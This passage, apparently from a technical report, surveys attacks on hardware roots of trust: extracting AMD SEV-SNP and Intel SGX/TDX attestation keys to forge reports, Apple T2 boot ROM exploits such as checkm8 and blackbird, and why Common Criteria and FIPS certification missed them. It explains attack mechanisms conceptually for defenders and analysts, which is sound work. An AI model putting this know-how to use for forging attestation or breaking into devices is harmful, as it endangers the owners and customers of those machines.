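AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. It issued the updates for Shen's physical attack as an extra layer of defence, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix for another attack that requires access to the motherboard. A customer who needs protection from physical attacks therefore cannot count on a fix.

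### A root of trust on a shared power supply

The Secure Processor doesn't have exposed wires like those of a discrete TPM, but it depends on a power supply designed for a large, fast chip. Such a chip needs a regulator that changes the voltage on command. On these servers, the regulator and its command wires are on the motherboard, where anyone who opens the case can reach them.

Jacob and colleagues expect that hiding the wires would only delay an attacker, who could interfere with other components of the power supply. Making the regulator accept only authenticated commands would not be enough either, since Buhren and Jacob point out that an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the processor would make voltage glitching harder, but an electromagnetic pulse from outside the package can also cause faults. That leaves defences inside the chip, such as glitch detectors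 and repeated checks.

A state attacker may be able to use this weakness without entering the data centre. Jacob and colleagues point out that someone could glitch a laptop before it reaches its owner and keep the extracted secret. The same would apply to a server with a vulnerable firmware TPM. An intelligence service that had the server for a few hours during shipping could later decrypt keys the owner created after delivery, if it could get a copy of the flash chip's contents. Software with enough privileges can sometimes make that copy without further access to the board.

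## Why can one extracted attestation key endanger servers the attacker never touches?

A remote customer usually checks that a genuine processor signed an attestation report, but not where that processor is. So an attacker can extract the key from a processor in their own laboratory and use it to sign reports for a different machine that has no protection. When AMD responded to the 2021 voltage glitch by saying an attacker needs physical access to the server, Buhren replied that a key from any genuine AMD processor would work, according to TechRadar.

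### How a customer decides to trust a server

Suppose a customer rents a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's memory encryption. As Buhren and Jacob describe it, the check works like this:

1. The Secure Processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and requests a report. It can add 512 bits of its own data, such as a hash of its new public key.
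3. The Secure Processor signs the measurement and the added data with the chip's endorsement key.
4. The customer sends the chip's identifier to AMD's key server and receives a certificate for that endorsement key.
5. The customer checks that the certificate leads back to AMD's root key for that processor generation.

If the measurement is also correct, the customer can encrypt a disk password with the virtual machine's public key and send it.

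An attacker with any chip's endorsement key can write the expected measurement into a report, add the hash of their own public key, and sign the result. AMD's server will supply a valid certificate because the key belongs to a genuine processor. The customer then encrypts the disk password with the attacker's public key, and the virtual machine that receives it may be running without memory encryption.

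The attacker still has to redirect the customer's data. Buhren and Jacob consider an insider who can use the cloud company's management tools to move virtual machines between servers. In SEV-SNP, a helper called a migration agent can handle these moves, and it receives the key to the exported memory. With a forged report, the insider can get a malicious agent accepted and then decrypt the memory. The victim's server can stay locked in its rack, running AMD's own firmware, throughout the attack.

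Buhren and Jacob signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys to prove that the keys were real. Anyone could check the signatures against the public keys on AMD's server.

### A key for each firmware version

The first versions of SEV used a single endorsement key for the life of each chip. After researchers used a firmware bug to extract these keys from Zen 1 processors, AMD could fix the bug but could not revoke the keys. Attestation reports included the firmware's version number, but an attacker with the key could write any number there.

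SEV-SNP replaced this with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which changes whenever AMD raises the firmware's security version number. The chip computes each key from a secret seed. The manufacturer stores the seed for the highest possible version, called the root seed, in fuses, which hold data permanently in the silicon. Each lower version's seed is a hash of the seed for the version just above it.

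Suppose version numbers go up to 10. Seed 10 is then the root seed, and each lower seed is the hash of the one above it. When the chip starts firmware at version 3, the boot ROM hashes the root seed seven times to get seed 3 and gives the firmware only that seed. The firmware can hash seed 3 to get seed 2, and hash that to get seed 1. But it would have to reverse five hashes to get seed 8, and nobody has a practical way to reverse even one.

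An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore sign reports as version 3 or older. A customer who demands version 8 will reject them:

| What the attacker has | Versions they can sign as | Result if the customer demands version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The old lifelong key | Any | Customer accepts the forgery |
| Seed 3 | 3 and older | Customer rejects it |
| Seed 8 | 8 and older | Customer accepts it until they demand version 9 |
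| The root seed | Any | Customer accepts it |

AMD's version numbers go up to 255, so version 3 is 252 hashes from the root seed. AMD ran the chain from high version numbers to low ones so that a server with new firmware could report an older version for compatibility.

The real scheme has separate version numbers for several components, including the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. The chip works through them in order, using the result for each component as the starting point for the next. An attacker with the seed for an old boot loader can therefore choose any version numbers for the components after it. Buhren and Jacob do not consider this a flaw, because the report still shows the old boot loader. But a verifier has to set a minimum version for every component, since a high microcode number can't be trusted if the boot loader is out of date.

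### What the voltage glitch obtained

The boot ROM reads the first version number from the firmware's header. AMD's signature normally guarantees that number, but the 2021 glitch made the boot ROM accept firmware that Buhren and Jacob had signed themselves, so they could claim version 255 and receive the secrets for the top of the chain. They computed the lifelong keys of all three processors they attacked, and the Zen 3 processor's versioned keys for every possible firmware version.

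This was the first public attack on SEV-SNP. It defeated the versioned keys without reversing a hash, because a version number is only a label AMD attaches to the code. Buhren and Jacob suggest computing the seeds from a hash of the firmware itself. Altered firmware would then get different seeds, which would be useless for forging reports. But every update would change the key, even one that fixed no security flaw, and a server could no longer report an older version.

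### The root seed of an Epyc Milan

In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can extract the root seed from an AMD Epyc Milan (Zen 3) server processor using software alone. They assume the attacker fully controls the server's software and can replace the firmware in its flash chip. In many servers, the attacker can replace that firmware through the built-in remote management controller.

The first of the attack's two parts, MilanLaunchy, takes over the Secure Processor through a weakness in how Milan decrypts its firmware. AMD disclosed the weakness in 2021 and released new firmware with a higher version number, but the boot ROM still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall it. By itself, MilanLaunchy doesn't defeat AMD's versioned keys, because it gives the attacker only the seed for the old version, which a careful customer will reject.

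The second part, BadFuse, gets the root seed. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to recover the seed. With it, they can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the first part, MilanLaunchy. In it, AMD calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is impossible on modern firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that one of its experts saw no need to act on BadFuse, because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a known flaw.

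Updating the customer's server doesn't prevent forged reports, because the attacker runs the old firmware on a machine they control. AMD's 2021 fix kept customers safe because old firmware could not produce new keys, but that protection depends on the root seed staying secret.

Shen and Qin tested only one processor model, the Epyc 7413, and did not show that the attack works on later generations. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors block MilanLaunchy with an extra check on decrypted firmware. That check does not settle whether the fuses in those processors are protected against writing, which matters if someone finds another way into their Secure Processors. Most of Shen and Qin's suggested repairs involve the boot ROM or the fuse hardware, so they could protect only future chips.

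### False reports from a genuine chip

An attacker does not always need to copy the key. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) got AMD's Secure Processor to sign false reports with a key that never left the chip.

Their attack uses Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, memory and other components. The motherboard's start-up code configures part of this network, although SEV-SNP is supposed to be secure even if that code is malicious. The researchers altered the routing so that some of the Secure Processor's writes never reached memory. The Secure Processor finished setting up SEV-SNP as usual, but the table that protects virtual machines' memory did not contain the values it had tried to write.

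Whoever controlled the host could then start an altered virtual machine and have the Secure Processor attest to the original one. This worked every time. The researchers could also read and change a running virtual machine's memory by turning on debugging after its owner had checked it. They tested the attack on their own motherboard, not on a commercial cloud.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes that AMD released in November and December 2025 for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists an effect only on integrity, although the researchers also used it to read memory. According to the notice, the lowest SEV firmware version a customer should accept is 29 for Milan, 28 for the Zen 4 lines and 5 for Zen 5.

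Customers who demand these versions are using AMD's versioned keys as designed. A server with older firmware cannot produce the newer key, so its owner cannot hide that it lacks the fix. On Milan, a signature from the newer key is much weaker evidence that the server has the fix, because someone who has extracted a root seed can sign as version 29 without installing it.

The same group's *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a second attack through Infinity Fabric, which again forged reports and turned on debugging, this time on Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD (2026) warns that one of the flaws behind it could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. The fixes are in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked. AMD's May notice originally gave version values for attestation, but the company removed them in September without stating a reason, so a customer can no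 longer learn from the notice which version to demand.

### An Intel key read from the memory wires

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel servers without breaking a security chip. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a feature such as SEV that protects a program or virtual machine from the rest of the server. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

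Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the data on the wires. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, while an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The interposer works with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

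The data on those wires is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An attacker who sees the same encrypted block twice at one address knows that the contents were the same both times, without being able to decrypt them.

This is enough to recover an ECDSA key. To multiply a point by the secret nonce, signing software often prepares a table of small multiples of that point, then takes the nonce a few bits at a time and looks up the matching entry. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce requires 64 lookups. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary matching encrypted blocks to table entries, then watched the lookups and used the dictionary to read off the nonce. They needed only one signature to compute the private key.

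On Intel servers, a protected program on the main processor holds the top attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign reports. The program's working data passes through ordinary memory, where the interposer can record it. After extracting the key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and produce valid SGX or TDX reports on any computer.

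The keys came from machines with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's attestation service gives to fully patched systems. Requiring newer firmware would therefore not have exposed the forgery, although it does when a key comes from an old version of AMD's firmware.

On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code takes the same time for every nonce, which prevents timing attacks like TPM-Fail but does not change what the interposer records. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor doesn't hide the signals on the wires either. The Secure Processor has its own memory inside the chip, and the researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key. The customer's keys were still exposed because the customer's software has to use main memory.

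### Nvidia's graphics processors and a shared master key

The forged Intel reports also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud customers use to keep AI models and data private. A customer may check two reports, one for the main processor's virtual machine and one for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They ran a language-model chat program without any protection, and it still passed the checks.

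The researchers did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. The GPU's report was genuine, but the customer had to rely on the protected virtual machine to link that report to the right computer. The Intel report was forged, and there was no protected virtual machine to make the link.

They also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key, which SGX is supposed to protect. The researchers used the interposer to extract another private key from one computer and used that key to obtain the master key, without needing to forge a report or reach any of the other computers.

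### The vendors' replies to TEE.fail

In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer at home if it can present a valid attestation report, so the person responsible for guarding the machine may be the attacker. Leaving physical security to whoever runs the server is reasonable in a well-guarded data centre, but a cloud customer there is still at risk if the verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor, because the key that signed a report may come from a machine outside the building.

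Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how its current processors encrypt memory. Its older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, so repeated data did not produce repeated encrypted blocks. That design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped it on servers so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

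### Revoking a key after a silent leak

The usual response to a stolen key is to revoke it. The maker adds the key's certificate to a public list, and verifiers reject any report that depends on it. Intel did this after the TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel then issued a notice telling operators to download a list issued after 9 November 2025. A verifier using an older stored copy would keep accepting the fakes, as a sample verification tool supplied with the service did.

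Intel could respond because the researchers made the theft public. An intelligence service that had extracted a key would keep quiet and might use it only a few times. The signatures would not reveal the theft.

Raising the minimum firmware version can help even when nobody knows which keys have leaked. On AMD servers, it makes every chip use a new key, so any key copied from the old version stops working. This fails if the attacker has the chip's root seed, because they can compute the new key too. It also doesn't stop an attack like TEE.fail, since someone who still has the machine can install the update and extract a key again.

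A verifier can also stop accepting a whole processor generation. AMD has a separate root key for each generation, so a customer worried about Milan could reject every report that leads back to Milan's root key. But that would exclude every uncompromised Milan server too, and few cloud companies could replace those servers quickly. A narrower option is to accept only processors whose identity and location the verifier already knows.

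Knowing where a processor is doesn't help if its key leaked before the processor arrived. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?*, a question posted on Intel's support forum by a user named Elod, is about restoring trust in a processor whose key someone might have stolen months or years before installation, for example if the processor was second-hand. Nobody had replied when the page was archived. Locking up such a server prevents further physical attacks but leaves the copied key valid, and the server's new owner may have no reason to request a revocation.

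## What does the boot ROM flaw in Apple's T2 chip allow, and why can it not be patched?

The T2 is a security chip in Intel-based Macs introduced from late 2017. An attacker who connects the right device to one of the Mac's USB-C ports can run their own code on the T2 before it checks any signature. Unlike the glitch on AMD's boot ROM, the attack exploits a programming mistake in the T2's boot ROM, which Apple cannot change in chips it has already made. However, restarting the chip removes the attacker's code, and the flaw alone doesn't decrypt a password-protected disk.

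### A phone chip inside a Mac

The T2 is a variant of the A10, a phone processor from 2016, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Macs boot securely, or can't* (2024). Duo's *Secure Boot in the Era of the T2* compares it to "a highly privileged iPhone soldered to the motherboard". The T2 runs its own operating system, bridgeOS, and contains a Secure Enclave, a separate core that handles keys.

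Apple added the T2 partly to stop physical attacks. Older Macs kept their UEFI firmware, the start-up code for the Intel processor, in a flash chip that an attacker with the right hardware could rewrite, as Apple's *UEFI firmware security in an Intel-based Mac* explains. In a T2 Mac, the T2 starts first and checks that firmware. Apple's *Boot process for an Intel-based Mac* gives the sequence:

1. The T2's boot ROM checks the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the T2's operating system.
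2. iBoot checks the bridgeOS kernel, the core of that operating system.
3. The kernel checks the UEFI firmware and places a copy in the T2's memory.
4. The Intel processor fetches this copy and runs it.
5. The UEFI firmware checks the macOS loader, which checks the macOS kernel.

The Intel processor cannot independently check the firmware it receives in step 4, so whoever controls the T2 can choose what the Intel processor runs first.

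The T2 also encrypts all data written to the internal drive and decrypts it when it is read. On laptops, the built-in keyboard connects to the T2, which passes each keystroke to macOS.

### Memory used after its release

If a T2 can't start normally, its boot ROM can enter Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode and wait for another computer to send it working software over USB. The ROM will run that software only if Apple has signed it, but it has to receive the data before it can check the signature, and the flaw is in the code that receives the data.

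The flaw is a common type of bug called use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and then uses it again through an old record of its address. By then the block may hold something else, such as the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who can influence what the program writes to the released block can redirect the program to their own code.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on this flaw. The flaw affects seven generations of Apple chips, from the A5 to the A11, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion list it as CVE-2019-8900 in their CERT Coordination Center notice.

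Their notice doesn't mention Macs. In December 2019 Rick Mark, one of several independent researchers studying the T2, noticed that its boot ROM was the same version as a vulnerable phone's, according to the timeline in ironPeak's *Crouching T2, Hidden Danger* (2020). Others in the group then copied the ROM out of a T2 and adapted the attack to it. The consultant who wrote the post contacted Apple repeatedly from August 2020 and published in October after getting no reply. The post locates the flaw in the Secure Enclave's operating system, but the researchers' attack targets the boot ROM of the T2's main core.

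### What an attacker can do from the T2

An attacker who runs code this early can change the bridgeOS kernel before it starts, which gives them full control of the T2's main core. They can then turn off later checks, for example by approving any extension to the macOS kernel. They can also bypass Activation Lock, which is meant to make a stolen Mac useless. A firmware password doesn't help, because the Mac can't prompt for it until the T2 is running.

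In October 2020 Mark's group, which called itself Team t8012 after Apple's internal name for the chip, demonstrated an attack on a laptop. TechRadar's *Mac chips have another major security flaw* quotes the group as saying that it replaced the UEFI firmware and could add a program that records every key the owner presses, without altering macOS. Software that examines only macOS would therefore not detect the attack. The keystroke recorder relies on a laptop's wiring, so it would not work the same way on a Mac with a separate keyboard.

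The attacker's code lasts only until the T2 restarts, when the unchanged boot ROM runs again and checks iBoot's signature as usual. But according to ironPeak, the T2 stays on when the owner shuts down the Mac, so a shutdown may not remove the code. Unplugging a rack-mounted Mac for shipping would remove the code.

The attacker has to return to collect a recorded password or leave a device attached that can transmit it. Restarting the T2 afterwards removes the recorder, but the attacker still has the password.

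### Why the disk stays encrypted

ironPeak says that an attacker who exploits the flaw does not immediately get the data if the owner uses FileVault, Apple's disk encryption setting. MacRumors' *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher* (2020), which uses ironPeak as its source, overstates what the researchers found when it opens by reporting that an attacker could circumvent disk encryption.

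The T2 encrypts the drive with a volume key, then encrypts the volume key with a second key. Apple's *Intro to FileVault* says that when FileVault is on, the second key depends on both the owner's password and a hardware key unique to the chip. Code running on the T2 has access to hardware that can use the hardware key, but not to the password.

When FileVault is off, the drive is still encrypted, but only the hardware key protects the volume key. Passware, which sells password-recovery tools to investigators, says its software decrypts such drives instantly.

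When the owner turned on FileVault may also matter. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of the Secure Enclave* (2025) suggests that an attacker might be able to decrypt a T2 Mac's drive using the volume key from before FileVault was turned on. Apple says a safeguard prevents this. An owner who turns on FileVault during the first setup avoids this possible risk.

### Blackbird and the Secure Enclave

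The Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM and checks its own operating system, so an attacker using checkm8 needs a second flaw to control it. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) pointed out that Apple had designed the enclave with another boot ROM attack in mind. Within a year, researchers had published a second flaw, called blackbird.

The enclave keeps its programs in a protected region of memory, but the chip's main core sets the boundaries of that region. The enclave's boot ROM has to check them, because otherwise the main core could write into the enclave's memory. *Prove that I had blackbird :)* (littlelailo, 2020) explains that this check is faulty. An attacker who already controls the main core can set boundaries that pass the check but don't protect the memory, and then run code on the enclave.

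The Chinese research group Pangu presented the flaw at a security conference in 2020. Soon afterwards Luca Todesco, who works on iPhone unlocking software, demonstrated it on a T2 Mac, according to iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n*. The Eclectic Light Company's *How the Secure Enclave protects your Mac* (2023) states that blackbird doesn't affect the T2's enclave, but Todesco's demonstration contradicts this. The iPhone Wiki's *Blackbird Exploit* also lists the T2 as vulnerable, along with the A8, A9 and A10. Blackbird works only together with checkm8 or a similar attack on the main core.

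With blackbird, an attacker can bypass a check that normally stops the T2 from decrypting data after it has started in DFU mode. The attacker still has to guess the password. Macs limit the number of attempts, but code running on the enclave may be able to remove that limit.

In 2022 Passware began selling a tool that gets past the limit, mainly to governments. The company gives details only to forensic examiners, so it is not clear whether the tool uses blackbird. Each guess has to run on the T2 itself, which manages 10 to 20 a second according to Passware's data sheet. On Macs without a T2, Passware reports more than 80,500 guesses a second with one graphics card. At those speeds, the longest times would be:

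| Passwords to try | T2 Mac, 15 a second | Older Mac, 80,500 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the 550,000 most common | 10 hours | 7 seconds |
| A list of 10 billion | 21 years | 35 hours |
| Every combination of 6 lower-case letters | 8 months | 64 minutes |
| Every combination of 10 lower-case letters | 298,000 years | 56 years |

9to5Mac's *T2 Mac security vulnerability means passwords can now be cracked* reports that cracking a six-character password takes about ten hours, which is the time needed to try a list of common passwords. A random six-letter password could take months.

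An attacker can add graphics cards to guess an older Mac's password faster, but can't speed up guessing on a T2 Mac by adding a second T2, because each chip has a different hardware key. A long random password therefore still protects the disk, even if the attacker controls the T2's enclave.

### A charger that starts recovery mode

To use checkm8, an attacker has to get the T2 into DFU mode, which normally means pressing a particular combination of buttons. Team t8012 found a way to enter DFU mode through the USB-C port alone.

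A USB-C charger and a computer exchange short control messages to agree on voltage and current. Apple added its own messages, which tell the port what to connect to its pins. According to Mark, quoted in 9to5Mac's *T2 exploit team demos a cable that hacks Mac without user intervention* (2020), one port on a T2 Mac can serve macOS, the T2's recovery mode, or the debugging connections of both processors. The team built a device that sends the right message, waits for the T2 to enter DFU mode and then runs the attack.

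9to5Mac describes the device as a modified cable, while the team describes it as about the size of a power charger. Someone still has to connect it to the Mac, but either could pass for an ordinary accessory, so the owner might connect it without knowing what it is.

The researchers said Apple could have prevented the PlugNPwn attack by requiring the user to press the power button, according to iDownloadBlog's *Security researchers demonstrate ‘PlugNPwn’ attack on T2-equipped Mac*. Mark suspected that states were already using the attack, but he offered no evidence.

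The debugging connections are less useful to an attacker than they seem. Apple normally keeps them off and allows only software it has signed to turn them on, but an attacker can use checkm8 to get around this restriction. According to Trail of Bits, though, turning on debugging on an iPhone makes the enclave switch to a different hardware key, so the owner's data can't be decrypted even with the right password.

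### What Apple can still do

Apple deliberately designed the T2 so that no update can change its boot ROM. If an update could replace the first code the chip runs, an attacker might be able to replace it too, and some earlier code would have to check the update. Because nobody can change the boot ROM, it is trustworthy after every restart, but Apple can't repair it either. Some chip designs reserve fuses for small corrections to the ROM, but Apple has announced no such repair for the T2.

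Apple can fix the code in new chips, as it did in the A12, but it kept selling older designs. Mark told 9to5Mac that Apple had released six new Mac models between checkm8 becoming public and October 2020, and he thought the company should have known by then that the T2 was vulnerable.

A second option is to add checks that don't depend on the boot ROM. Chips from the A11 onward have Sealed Key Protection, which makes the keys to the user's data unavailable if someone has changed the system software without permission. Apple says separate hardware registers support this protection, so it does not rely on the enclave. The A10 lacks those registers, and Apple does not list the T2 among the chips with Sealed Key Protection.

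Apple also gives owners a way to return a machine to a known condition. In the 2019 talk *Behind the Scenes of iOS and Mac Security*, Krstić, then Apple's head of security engineering, listed this among the company's requirements for secure boot on the Mac. The owner puts the affected Mac into DFU mode and connects it to a second, trusted Mac, which installs fresh firmware and can erase the drive. The attack uses the same recovery mode, so Apple could not have left out DFU mode without losing this repair method.

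Cutting the T2's power before restoring it would be sensible, since an attacker's code that was still running might imitate the recovery mode. Restoring the Mac also doesn't prevent the same attack from being repeated. Mark suggested that Apple provide a tool to check whether a T2 had been altered, so that owners would at least know when to restore it. Hatleback and colleagues conclude that only a device with a different chip is certain to be immune.

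### A new flaw in the chips that fixed checkm8

On 18 June 2026 the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13, the first two generations of iPhone processor without the checkm8 flaw. *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) also lists two watch chips, the S4 and S5, as affected.

The attack again goes through USB in DFU mode, but this time the flaw is in the USB controller hardware, which Apple obtained from the design company Synopsys. The controller writes incoming packets directly to memory and keeps track of where the next one should go. After several packets, it moves this write position back by a fixed distance to reuse the same space. That distance is correct only for full-size packets. If the packets are shorter, the position moves back too far, and an attacker can repeat this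 to make the controller overwrite other data in memory.

A separate circuit should prevent this by limiting which parts of memory the controller can reach. In the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13, Apple left that circuit in a mode that lets everything through. Apple configured it correctly in the A14 and later chips, so the controller's error does no harm there. The A11 is unaffected because its USB software resets the controller's position after every packet.

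The A13 took more work to attack than the A12 because it authenticates some of the addresses that a program jumps to, but Paradigm Shift got around this protection. An attacker needs physical possession of the device, and also needs a small microcontroller board because an ordinary USB controller can't send the malformed packets. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the attack finishes in under two seconds. The researchers did not break into the Secure Enclave, but they warned that control of the boot ROM could open new ways to attack it.

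The T2 is not on the researchers' list of chips affected by usbliter8. It derives from the older A10, so its known boot ROM flaw is checkm8. In 2020, ironPeak expected Apple to release a corrected T2, perhaps based on the A12. That chip would have been safe from checkm8 but might well have had the usbliter8 flaw, which was not yet public.

By 15 July the forensic software company Elcomsoft had modified the new attack for the A12 and was working to add it to its own products, according to its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026).

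### Recovery ports on servers

Ordinary servers don't contain the affected Apple chips, although Apple did sell a rack-mounted Mac Pro with a T2. The same kind of mistake can occur in any security chip whose boot ROM accepts outside data, and a server's chip needs some way to recover from damaged firmware. During recovery, the chip uses the port, the code that reads from it and the circuit that handles the connection before it has verified anything. All three are therefore part of the root of trust, even if the chip's maker bought the circuit from another company.

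As Apple's case shows, the same USB controller can be harmful in one chip and harmless in the next, depending on a single setting in the boot ROM. A server's owner therefore could not determine from a list of purchased parts whether the chip is safe.

How much an attacker gains depends on which secrets the chip has locked before its recovery code runs. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a recovery-mode flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra processors, which are used in embedded devices. The attacker's code runs before the chip locks anything, so it can read secrets stored in the fuses. In a server chip with the same flaw, those secrets might include the seed for an endorsement key, which the attacker could still use after a restart.

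A recovery port that only a technician can reach gives some protection against attacks from outside the building. But if the server's management controller can start recovery mode and send data to it, an intruder who takes over that controller may not need to connect a cable.

A boot ROM flaw can also become known late in a server's life. Paradigm Shift published its attack on the A12 nearly eight years after the chip went on sale in 2018. If a server chip had such a flaw, every machine with that chip would be affected, and the operator could remove the flaw only by replacing the machines.

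## Why did security certification miss these flaws?

Three of the five attacks broke chips that had already passed a security evaluation by an independent laboratory: Infineon's chips (ROCA), STMicroelectronics' TPM (TPM-Fail), and the NXP chips attacked in the Titan Security Key. AMD's Secure Processor and Apple's T2 have no known certificate for resisting the kind of attack that broke them, so their failures are not evidence against certification.

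### Common Criteria and its two scales

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a "security target", which defines the product and the protection it claims. Many vendors start from a protection profile, a template for one type of product, such as TPMs. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor then gives the target and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target and runs its own tests. A national body, such as Germany's BSI, reviews the work and issues the certificate. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of every Common Criteria certificate the researchers could collect.

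The best-known certification result is the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. It mostly reflects how thoroughly the vendor documented and tested the design and how closely the laboratory checked that work. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that a correct development process will probably produce a secure product. At the highest levels, the vendor must formally verify the specification but not the code.

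A separate grade for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and sets how much effort the easiest practical attack must take. EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, but a vendor can add a higher grade and advertise the result as "EAL4+". A chip with EAL4+ and AVA_VAN.5 has therefore faced a harder attack test than one with plain EAL5, which includes AVA_VAN.4.

### What FIPS 140 asks

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its second version, FIPS 140-2, was in force when researchers broke most of these chips. It has four levels of physical security:

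| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | Hard coatings or strong enclosures, and key erasure when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

No level of FIPS 140-2 required resistance to side channels, so buyers could not rely on a certificate to rule out timing leaks. A vendor that built in a defence against timing or power measurements had to describe it, but the standard had no test for whether it worked. FIPS 140-3, which NIST adopted in 2019, has a section on side-channel attacks, but NIST had approved no tests for them when it introduced the standard.

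### The record, chip by chip

| Broken part | Certification | Attack published |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon chips with the ROCA flaw | Common Criteria, including certificates from 2012 and 2013 | 2017 |
| STMicroelectronics TPM | Common Criteria EAL4+ (2018) and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | 2019 |
| NXP P5x family | Common Criteria, most recently in 2015 | 2021 |
| Infineon chips with the EUCLEAK flaw | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations, 2010 to 2024 | 2024 |

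ROCA shows how hard it can be to trace a flaw through certificates. In June 2017 an Austrian provider's warning about weak RSA keys went to all EU members. It named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from those products to two chip certificates, and found more than 100 other certificates that referred to the same chips. None of these covered Estonia's identity card, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To connect the card to the warning, officials would have had to know that the library was the common factor.

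The STMicroelectronics TPM is the most direct certification failure. It leaked its keys through timing, although the protection profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks, as Moghimi and colleagues point out. Their paper names one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later matched the vulnerable firmware to six. Moghimi and colleagues also studied Intel's firmware TPM but reported no comparable certificate for it.

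NXP's P5x chips were old by the time of the Titan attack. According to Roche, Google launched the Titan token three years after the P5x family received its last Common Criteria certificate. The certificate for the vulnerable library dates from 2010.

For EUCLEAK, Roche counted 77 certification reports across four generations of Infineon chips, plus 27 reports on smaller changes. The TPMs were certified at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade. The smart card he used to develop the attack had its own EAL5+ certificate.

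### Scoring the EUCLEAK attack

To decide whether a chip earns its AVA_VAN grade, evaluators give each attack points for the effort it takes. The total combines points for identification (creating the attack) and exploitation (repeating it). The European tables for smart cards and similar chips, which ENISA took over from an earlier joint interpretation by national certification bodies, cover six factors:

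- **Time:** from less than an hour to more than a month, with a higher step for some attacks that would take over four months.
- **Expertise:** from a layman to a team of experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the design:** from public documents to secrets that only a few of the maker's employees know.
- **Access:** mainly how many copies of the chip the attacker uses up.
- **Equipment:** "standard" if it costs up to €10,000, "specialized" up to €200,000, and "bespoke" above that.
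- **Special samples:** copies with known keys or some defences switched off.

An attack that scores below 21 points is too easy for AVA_VAN.3. The minimum is 25 for AVA_VAN.4 and 31 for AVA_VAN.5.

Laboratories don't normally publish their scores, but Roche's account of EUCLEAK has enough detail to estimate one. The table shows the score for the attack as it stood just before publication. The facts come from Roche, and estimated points are marked.

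| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | A two-year project with long breaks, then slightly over a day per key |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | One expert in each phase (estimate) |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Public documents only |
| Access | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten tokens |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Electromagnetic measuring equipment, rated as specialized (estimate) |
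| Special samples | 2 | n/a | A practice card on public sale, but not known to be a substitute (estimate) |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **27 points** |

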